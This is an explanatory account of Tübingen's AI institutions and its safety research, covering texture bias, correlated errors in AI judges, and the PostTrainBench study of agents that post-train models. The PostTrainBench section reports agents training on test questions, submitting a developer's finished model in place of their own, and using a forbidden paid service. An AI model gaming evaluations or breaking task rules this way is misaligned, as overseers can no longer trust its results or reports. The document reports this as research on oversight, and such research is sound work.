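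On 42 black-hole mergers, the median effective size was about 10 per cent of the number of proposals. By the group's comparison, this was about a hundred times better than standard methods achieve, and a trained network needs little computation to make proposals. The weights also correct the network's errors, and a very low effective size is a sign that physicists should not trust the answer for that event. The one-second analysis of merging neutron stars from 2025 grew out of this work.

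In its second term, the Machine Learning Cluster of Excellence will work on reliability, robustness and interpretability, which the University of Tübingen's *We made it our Cluster of Excellence secures another funding period* lists as the remaining weaknesses of machine learning. All nine of the cluster's group leaders from the first term found follow-up posts, including assistant and tenure-track professorships, according to the university's *Cluster of Excellence Machine Learning a stepping stone for young researchers*.

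### Cyber Valley GmbH

Cyber Valley had no legal form of its own for its first five years. In 2021 the partners chose to make it an ordinary limited company (a GmbH), after also considering an association and a charitable company. Florian Mayer, its managing director, recalls in Cyber Valley's *2021* (2026) that this was the hardest part of the change, and that universities, companies and public bodies brought different expectations.

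The state funds Cyber Valley GmbH, which provides support services such as start-up programmes, networks for investors and companies, press work and public events. The research institutions form the Innovation Campus. According to Cyber Valley (2026), its members in 2026 were MPI-IS, the universities of Tübingen and Stuttgart, two Fraunhofer institutes, the ELLIS Institute and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The list includes none of the companies that helped to found the consortium, and there is now a separate Corporate Network for companies.

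Mayer counts winning "societal acceptance" for new technologies among the GmbH's core tasks, and in the same answer he praises the Public Advisory Board for raising critical questions. These aims conflict more than he acknowledges. A company charged with promoting acceptance has good reason to organise public discussions but little reason to want one to end in a refusal, which the Alliance had sought.

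### The ELLIS Institute

The European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) began with an open letter in April 2018, in which Schölkopf, Bethge and other European researchers warned that Europe was falling behind in machine learning as American companies and universities hired away its best scientists. They proposed a network of outstanding laboratories across several countries, modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. The network started that December. Most of its sites are "units", groups of researchers at existing universities and institutes, and for several years it had no institute of its own.

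Most of the money for the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen came from Hans-Werner Hector, a co-founder of the software company SAP. He, Kretschmann, Schölkopf and Engler signed a funding agreement in Stuttgart's Neues Schloss on 27 January 2022, according to idw (2022), a German science news service. Cyber Valley's *First ELLIS Institute in Tübingen gets go-ahead* reported that the Hector Foundation II promised €100 million over ten years and the state added €25 million. The institute launched publicly on 30 June 2023, and the science minister, Petra Olschowski, opened it on 21 June 2024. Schölkopf is its scientific director, and Volker Maria Geiß was its chief executive at the opening.

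Hector's gift pays for research posts, modern workplaces and the groups' working conditions. The institute recruits its principal investigators internationally and names them Hector Endowed ELLIS Fellows. They can hold joint appointments with MPI-IS and the university. Jonas Geiping and Antonio Orvieto, for example, lead groups at both the ELLIS Institute and MPI-IS.

The founders promised these researchers "the greatest possible freedom". For researchers a few years past a doctorate, the important part is leading their own group and choosing its questions, because many at that stage in German universities still work under a professor. The principal investigators can also bring in outside money. In 2026 one of them, Maksym Andriushchenko, won $1 million from the American funder Coefficient Giving for his AI safety group.

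ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2024) quotes Geiß as saying that the foundation's support means freedom for the institute. He has a point. The foundation has no product to sell, so the critics' objection to company money has less force here. But one donor supplies four-fifths of the €125 million, and his pledge covers only ten years. By then the institute will need a second gift or more public money.

The joint appointments make the institutions hard to separate. Schölkopf is a director at MPI-IS, co-director of the Tübingen AI Center and scientific director of the ELLIS Institute, and both MPI-IS and the ELLIS Institute are partners of the cluster, according to AlphaGalileo's *Six Clusters of Excellence for the University of Tübingen*. This overlap helps with recruitment, because colleagues, doctoral students and computers are already in place when a newcomer arrives. But adding up the institutions'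 staff numbers or lists of successes could count the same person or paper several times. The university plans another structure, a Tübingen AI Campus, to coordinate its growing work in the field, idw reported in March 2026.

### New partners, more money and new buildings

The consortium also took in new research partners. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, whose institutes develop technology for industry, joined in 2019. At the opening of the ELLIS Institute, Olschowski announced that the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) was joining. KIT is both a technical university and a large national research centre. Its long experience in robots, production machines and materials suited the consortium's second phase, which began that day and concentrates on robotics and health.

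By then the state had put more than €370 million into the innovation campus, according to Cyber Valley, over seven times the €50 million it had first promised. The usual figure in late 2022 was about €165 million, which left out another €180 million that the state had set aside for buildings that year. If the later total includes the buildings, as seems likely, the comparable figure for 2022 is €345 million, and the increase over the next year and a half was about €25 million. The 2024 announcement gives no breakdown, so it is unclear whether the total includes the state's payments to the AI Center and the ELLIS Institute.

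Whatever the larger sum includes, it changes the old argument about who pays. The companies originally contributed at most 28 cents to the research fund for each euro of the state's first €50 million. Measured against €370 million, those contributions come to between two and four cents per euro, although this leaves out the endowed chairs, the companies' own laboratories and anything they have paid into the fund since.

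The buildings came more slowly than the funding. The founders had put off a shared building to a second phase, and at the fifth anniversary in 2021 a release on idw still called for the infrastructure to expand "very quickly". The Cyber Valley 1 building followed in November 2025. A start-up campus is planned next for a large plot on the Obere Viehweide, and its design was settled in the summer of 2026. It is to hold more than 1,000 jobs instead of the 700 first planned, according to Südwest Presse's *Cyber Valley Start-up Campus*. That is more than the 800 jobs Bosch and Amazon together had planned when the critics were warning about rents.

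### The verdict after ten years

Cyber Valley celebrated its tenth anniversary on the Obere Viehweide on 9 September 2026. The state's new minister-president, Cem Özdemir, and Palmer gave opening speeches. That afternoon Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Cyber Valley feiert Jubiläum* called the record mixed, with first-rate research but few products. Südwest Presse's *Zehn Jahre Cyber Valley in Tübingen* reported that Palmer appealed to industry and that Özdemir met a humanoid robot.

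The praise for the research is well supported. The cluster won its second term against national competition, and the federal government turned a small project grant for the AI Center into a standing budget. There is less evidence about products, and most of it comes from Cyber Valley itself.

Cyber Valley likes to cite the size of its Start-up Network. *Cyber Valley expands start-up and investor networks* reported 36 members, and by June 2024 there were 67, with another three to five joining every month, according to Olschowski. The official announcements describe the 67 as companies founded in the network or as spin-offs, which overstates Cyber Valley's role. One member, Computomics, was founded in 2012, four years before Cyber Valley, though joining the network may well have helped it. The Tübingen company uses machine learning for plant breeding and raised €6.3 million in August 2026.

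Investment is a somewhat better measure. Several of the 67 had raised millions from international investors by 2024, according to idw. Cyber Valley reported that in July 2026 Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation selected ten teams in Europe for €3 million in funding, including the start-ups Ontic Labs and Feyer, which joined the network that September. Such awards show that experts think the technology is promising, but they come before a product, and in this case the money was again public. A foundation pays for Cyber Valley's AI Incubator, which had 25 founders in its fourth round in 2024 and finished its ninth in October 2026. The 2024 announcement of the consortium's new phase gives no figures for the start-ups' sales, employees or patents, which would be much better evidence of whether research had become business.

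Meshcapade, which grew out of Black's department at MPI-IS, sells software that builds moving 3D human bodies from images and video. There are only a handful of such companies, a modest result for a consortium that took Silicon Valley as its model.

There are few products partly because the AI Center has had its full budget only since 2022, the ELLIS Institute opened in 2024, and the start-up campus is still a plan. Products are also the wrong measure for some of these bodies. The cluster exists to serve other sciences and the ELLIS Institute to do basic research, so neither has failed if it founds no companies. The criticism does apply to the consortium, because its founders wanted new companies from the start.

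Cyber Valley's leadership hardly disputes this. Three months before the anniversary, Mayer said that the region had excellent basic research and still had "great potential" to turn more of it into products, services and business models. He thinks organisations like his can speed this up by bringing researchers and companies together, as the founders said in 2016. In 2024 the consortium called itself Europe's largest centre for AI and robotics, but it now calls itself "one of" the largest.

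## AI safety and robustness research in Tübingen, 2018–2026

Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data or have been deliberately altered. Tübingen researchers worked on it well before the city had any group with "AI safety" in its name. In October 2018, the federal research ministry awarded the city an AI centre whose stated topic was robust learning algorithms. A month later, a team at the university published an image-classifier experiment that other researchers still use and dispute.

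### Cats with elephant skin

In 2018 most researchers assumed that image classifiers recognise objects by shape, as people do. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether classifiers instead rely on surface texture, such as fur or skin. They studied convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers of the time, trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The senior members of the team were Matthias Bethge, Felix Wichmann and Wieland Brendel.

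The team used style transfer software, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four networks then sorted the images into 16 categories. The people saw each image for 300 milliseconds, and their instructions did not mention shape or texture.

The score is the share of answers that name the shape, among those that name one of the two objects in the image. Most people labelled a cat with elephant skin a cat, while ResNet-50 usually labelled it an elephant. People scored 95.9 per cent. The four networks scored between 17.2 per cent (VGG-16) and 42.9 per cent (AlexNet), with ResNet-50, the newest, at 22.1 per cent.

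One likely reason is that a network can do well on ImageNet using texture alone. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an animal's shape, still had the right category among its first five guesses 70 per cent of the time. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The small-patch network scored only 10 per cent on these pictures, but a ResNet-50 trained on them reached a shape share of 81 per cent.

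The retrained network also classified distorted images more accurately than the ordinary one for every type of distortion tested except blurring. These included noise and changes of contrast, and none had been used in its training. On undistorted photographs it was less accurate, and its top-ranked label was correct 60.2 per cent of the time, down from 76.1. Training on both kinds of picture and then briefly on ordinary photographs alone raised this to 76.7 per cent.

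These figures are dated, since the four networks are from 2012 to 2015. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported a shape share of 87 per cent for a much larger network of a newer type. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reported 92 to 99 per cent, which is the human range, for classifiers made out of image generators. Models that combine vision with language fall in between. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, including Geirhos, found shares of about 53 to 74 per cent when they asked such models to pick a category. Changing only the wording of the question moved the share between 49 and 72 per cent. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) still found a preference for texture in standard vision networks, but much less of it in networks whose training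 included language.

Researchers also dispute what the 2018 test measured. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time from ordinary images instead of setting two against each other. ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when a filter smoothed the texture away, but only 28 per cent when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes but leaves texture intact. A network that relied mainly on texture should have done better on the shuffled images than on the smoothed ones. On the shuffled images, people kept 76 per cent of their accuracy and a ResNet-50 trained by current methods kept 62 per cent.

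Burgert and colleagues also note that the texture in the 2018 images covered the background as well as the object, which favoured texture in networks that add up evidence from the whole picture. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise the score itself. A model that names the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent gets the same shape share, 80 per cent, as one that names them in 80 and 20 per cent, though the first model recognises hardly anything. They also found many of the images hard to recognise, which Geirhos and colleagues had conceded in a footnote.

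The criticism does not change how the networks classified the conflicting images. It does undermine the general conclusion that networks rely on texture where people rely on shape, because a network can follow one cue when cues conflict without depending on that cue most. The gain in robustness from repainted pictures is a separate result and still stands, but shape may not be the reason for it. Burgert and colleagues cite later work in which the repainting itself seems to help, regardless of its effect on the shape share.

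### Four groups and their questions

Brendel now leads the Robust Machine Learning group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and is still working on the same problem as in 2018. His group wants to build vision systems that "see and understand the world like humans", according to the institute. He also co-founded the start-up Ontic Labs.

Three other groups at the institute work on the safety of large language models, the general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of text. AI safety research aims to prevent harm caused by people misusing AI systems, or by the systems making errors or pursuing unintended goals. Much of this research concerns agents, language models connected to tools so that they can run programs, search the web and work through a long task without a person approving each step.

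Jonas Geiping's group studies the safety and efficiency of machine-learning models. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, his basic questions are whether anyone can ever make these models "safe" and how to define the word. He also studies how to train strong models with little computing power, and whether making a model more efficient also makes it less safe.

Maksym Andriushchenko started his AI Safety and Alignment group on 1 September 2025. Alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals people intend. He had studied partly in Tübingen, completed his doctorate at EPFL in Lausanne in 2024, and worked on safety with OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI safety institute (ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI Safety and Alignment*). His group studies how to align autonomous agents, how to test models rigorously, and how models generalise from their training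 data. In a talk that month, he argued that aligning and monitoring agents would need new algorithms (Friday Talks 2025). His priorities have since moved towards AI that does AI research. At MATS, where he mentors newcomers to the field, he lists first the risks of automating AI research and the prospects for automating safety research (MATS's *Maksym Andriushchenko*).

Sahar Abdelnabi arrived from Microsoft Research in Cambridge a month after Andriushchenko, according to Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*. Her group, COMPASS, studies how to build agents that stay safe and steerable when they deal with people, attackers and one another. Its topics include deception, agents with long-term memory and self-improving agents, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Cooperative Machine Intelligence for People-Aligned Safe Systems*. None of the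 four groups lists military use as a topic, although it was one of the 2018 protesters' main worries.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

Language models produce more work than people have time to check, so developers increasingly use one model to grade or train another. This helps only if the second model detects the first one's errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' errors overlap. Shashwat Goel, who conceived the project, worked at the ELLIS Institute and MPI-IS. His co-authors included Geiping and Bethge, as well as researchers from Hyderabad, Stanford and the company Contextual AI.

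Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to subtract the agreement that would occur by chance. Geirhos and two colleagues had devised one in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. Goel and colleagues extended it to multiple-choice questions:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as two independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they agree completely. If a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies and every question has n options, then:

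chance agreement = a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)·(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong and choose the same wrong option.

If two models each get eight of ten four-option questions right, their chance agreement is 0.8·0.8 + 0.2·0.2/3, or about 0.653. If they give the same wrong answers to the same two questions, they agree on all ten and κ is 1. If they miss the same two but choose different wrong answers, they agree on eight, and κ is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. If they miss different questions, they agree on six and κ is about −0.15. Only in this last case is each model right wherever the other is wrong. The 2020 measure gives 1 in the first two cases, because it records only whether each answer is right.

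The full version also uses the models' confidence. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give each option and adds up the products. It measures accuracy as the average probability given to the correct option. If one model splits 49 to 51 between two options and the other splits 51 to 49, they count as agreeing about half the time, whereas comparing only their top answers would show complete disagreement.

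The team first studied how language models judge other models' answers. Thirty-nine models answered 8,707 difficult questions in their own words, and nine judge models marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the solution. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Part of this link is legitimate, since good models resemble good judges, but a link remained after the team controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did clearly better when both answered the questions as multiple choice. Choosing a judge that is not among the models being compared therefore does not make the marking fair.

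Similarity between models also affected training. In 180 training runs, a larger model learned from the answers of a smaller one that had been prepared for the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, above the smaller models' 79.2. The larger models gained most when the two had initially made different mistakes, which suggests that the smaller models passed on knowledge that the larger ones lacked.

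Finally, the team compared 130 published models on two large sets of questions. More accurate models made more similar errors, even though the team compared only models of similar accuracy from different developers. If this trend continues, AI checkers will become less independent while people rely on them more.

The evidence for that trend comes from openly available models from 2024 and earlier, tested on multiple-choice questions. Goel and colleagues also note that they found correlations, not causes. Showing that similarity itself biases a judge would require making a model less similar without making it worse, and nobody had a good way to do that yet.

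### Can AI agents train other models?

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known study from Andriushchenko's group, where Ben Rank is a doctoral student. Bethge also took part, as did Ameya Prabhu, another of Goel's co-authors. The team came from the ELLIS Institute, MPI-IS, the Tübingen AI Center, the university and the company Thoughtful Lab.

A language model starts as a "base model", which can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, for instance on examples of good answers. Rank and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do post-training on their own. Each agent received a base model, a test to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one powerful graphics processor, but no starter code or training data. The study paired each of four small base models with each of seven tests,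 from school arithmetic to medical advice, for 28 pairings in total. The agents could use any method, but they could not train on the test questions, tamper with the test or hand in a different model. Another language model checked for violations, and any run it flagged received only the original base model's score.

In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a Google model better at writing short programs. Its first attempt used about 200,000 examples and ran out of time after almost six hours. It cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file and then trained once more on 30,000. The Google model went from solving none of the problems to solving 37 per cent. Using Claude cost $4.62, not counting the processor.

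The best agent overall, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5 to 23.2 per cent. The developers' own post-trained versions of the models averaged 51.1 per cent. The average gives more weight to tests on which professional post-training makes less difference, so graduate-level science counts about three times as much as function calling (writing correct commands for other software).

Most of the improvement was easy to achieve. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and showing them a few solved examples, with no training, raised their average to 18.1 per cent. Opus 4.6 raised the function-calling score from 1.5 to 75.9 per cent, but the competition mathematics score only from 1.7 to 5.0. Its models scored 25.5 per cent on the science test, where guessing gives 25.

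Agents beat the professionals in a few narrow cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one Google model to score 89 per cent on a function-calling test, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. The agent had only that test to prepare for, whereas Google had wanted a model that was good at many things.

The agents' cheating has attracted as much interest as their scores. In an audit of the agents added later in the study, the judge raised 23 flags for five agents. Most were for training on test questions, which some agents had copied into their training data and presented as new examples. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, repeatedly failed to train a model and submitted the developer's finished version instead, noting the substitution in the code. In a separate case, GPT-5.1 Codex Max recorded early on that the rules forbade it to generate training data with a paid OpenAI service, but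 did so about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could process.

Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but their results support this only weakly, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6 per cent and had no flags. Some violations may have been mistakes. The function-calling questions were stored online under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used them as training data, with violations on three of the four base models. The same agent trained the Google model to 89 per cent on the function-calling test. Flagged runs lose their scores, so that result should come from a clean run, unless the judge missed a violation. The team says the judge can both miss violations and flag clean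 runs.

The judge's errors matter more given what Goel and colleagues found. They studied how factual answers are marked, not how cheating is detected, so their result may not apply here. It is still a good reason to use several unrelated judges or to have people check a sample.

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9 per cent, and Opus 4.6 more than doubled that within about six months. In June 2026, *AutoTrainess* (2026) raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2 to 26.9 per cent by giving it a fixed workflow for planning, training and testing. The gain is small, given that the same model had scored 20.2 per cent in the Tübingen team's runs. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) was using the benchmark on newer agents such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) described a way to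 train agents specifically for post-training. The March figures are therefore a baseline and do not show what agents can do now.

The benchmark can serve as a warning of how close AI is to automating AI research, but it also gives developers a target to improve on. Rank and colleagues want to extend it to test whether agents obey safety rules while they do research, which would make it more useful for safety. The paper won a best-paper award at a 2026 workshop on self-improving AI, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Teaching AI to Improve AI* (2026).

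### Advising governments

Andriushchenko also assesses AI capabilities for governments. He was one of three chapter leads of the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, and oversaw the sections on what general-purpose AI can do now and may do in future. The British government commissioned the report, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led it, and more than 100 experts wrote it. Schölkopf was a senior adviser, as he had been in 2025. The report presents evidence on risks and technical remedies but does not recommend policies, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026*.

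The same month, the institute announced that Schölkopf had joined the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Cyber Valley says he will represent Germany there. It also reports that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is giving Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping two years of funding for safety research.

### Teaching and reading groups

Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping taught a master's course in the summer of 2026. The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* gives the dates as 13 April to 20 July, with a lecture and exercises every Monday on the Cyber Valley campus. The course was worth six credits, or about 180 hours of work, and the university's module entry requires a project and a written exam. It began with how language models fail, such as by stating invented facts, then covered alignment, the oversight of systems that people can no longer easily check,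 and methods for examining what happens inside a model. The module entry lists the course as offered irregularly and gives no date for another.

The university also has a reading group on the philosophy of machine learning, PhilML, organised by Timo Freiesleben, Ben Höltgen and Sebastian Zezulka. The group lists terms from January 2023 to August 2025. In the summer of 2023 it met for an hour on Mondays, usually every two weeks, in the AI research building, and was open to any interested student or researcher. It focuses mainly on the philosophy of science, but the readings that summer included Schölkopf on causality, an essay on whether ChatGPT understands anything, and a collection of anecdotes in which simulated evolution produced results its programmers had not expected.

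Students can also meet people interested in AI risk through Effective Altruism Tübingen, a university group that holds talks, discussions and social events on Wednesday evenings. Effective altruism is a movement to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members regard AI safety as one of them. The Tübingen group's programme covers the movement's ideas in general.
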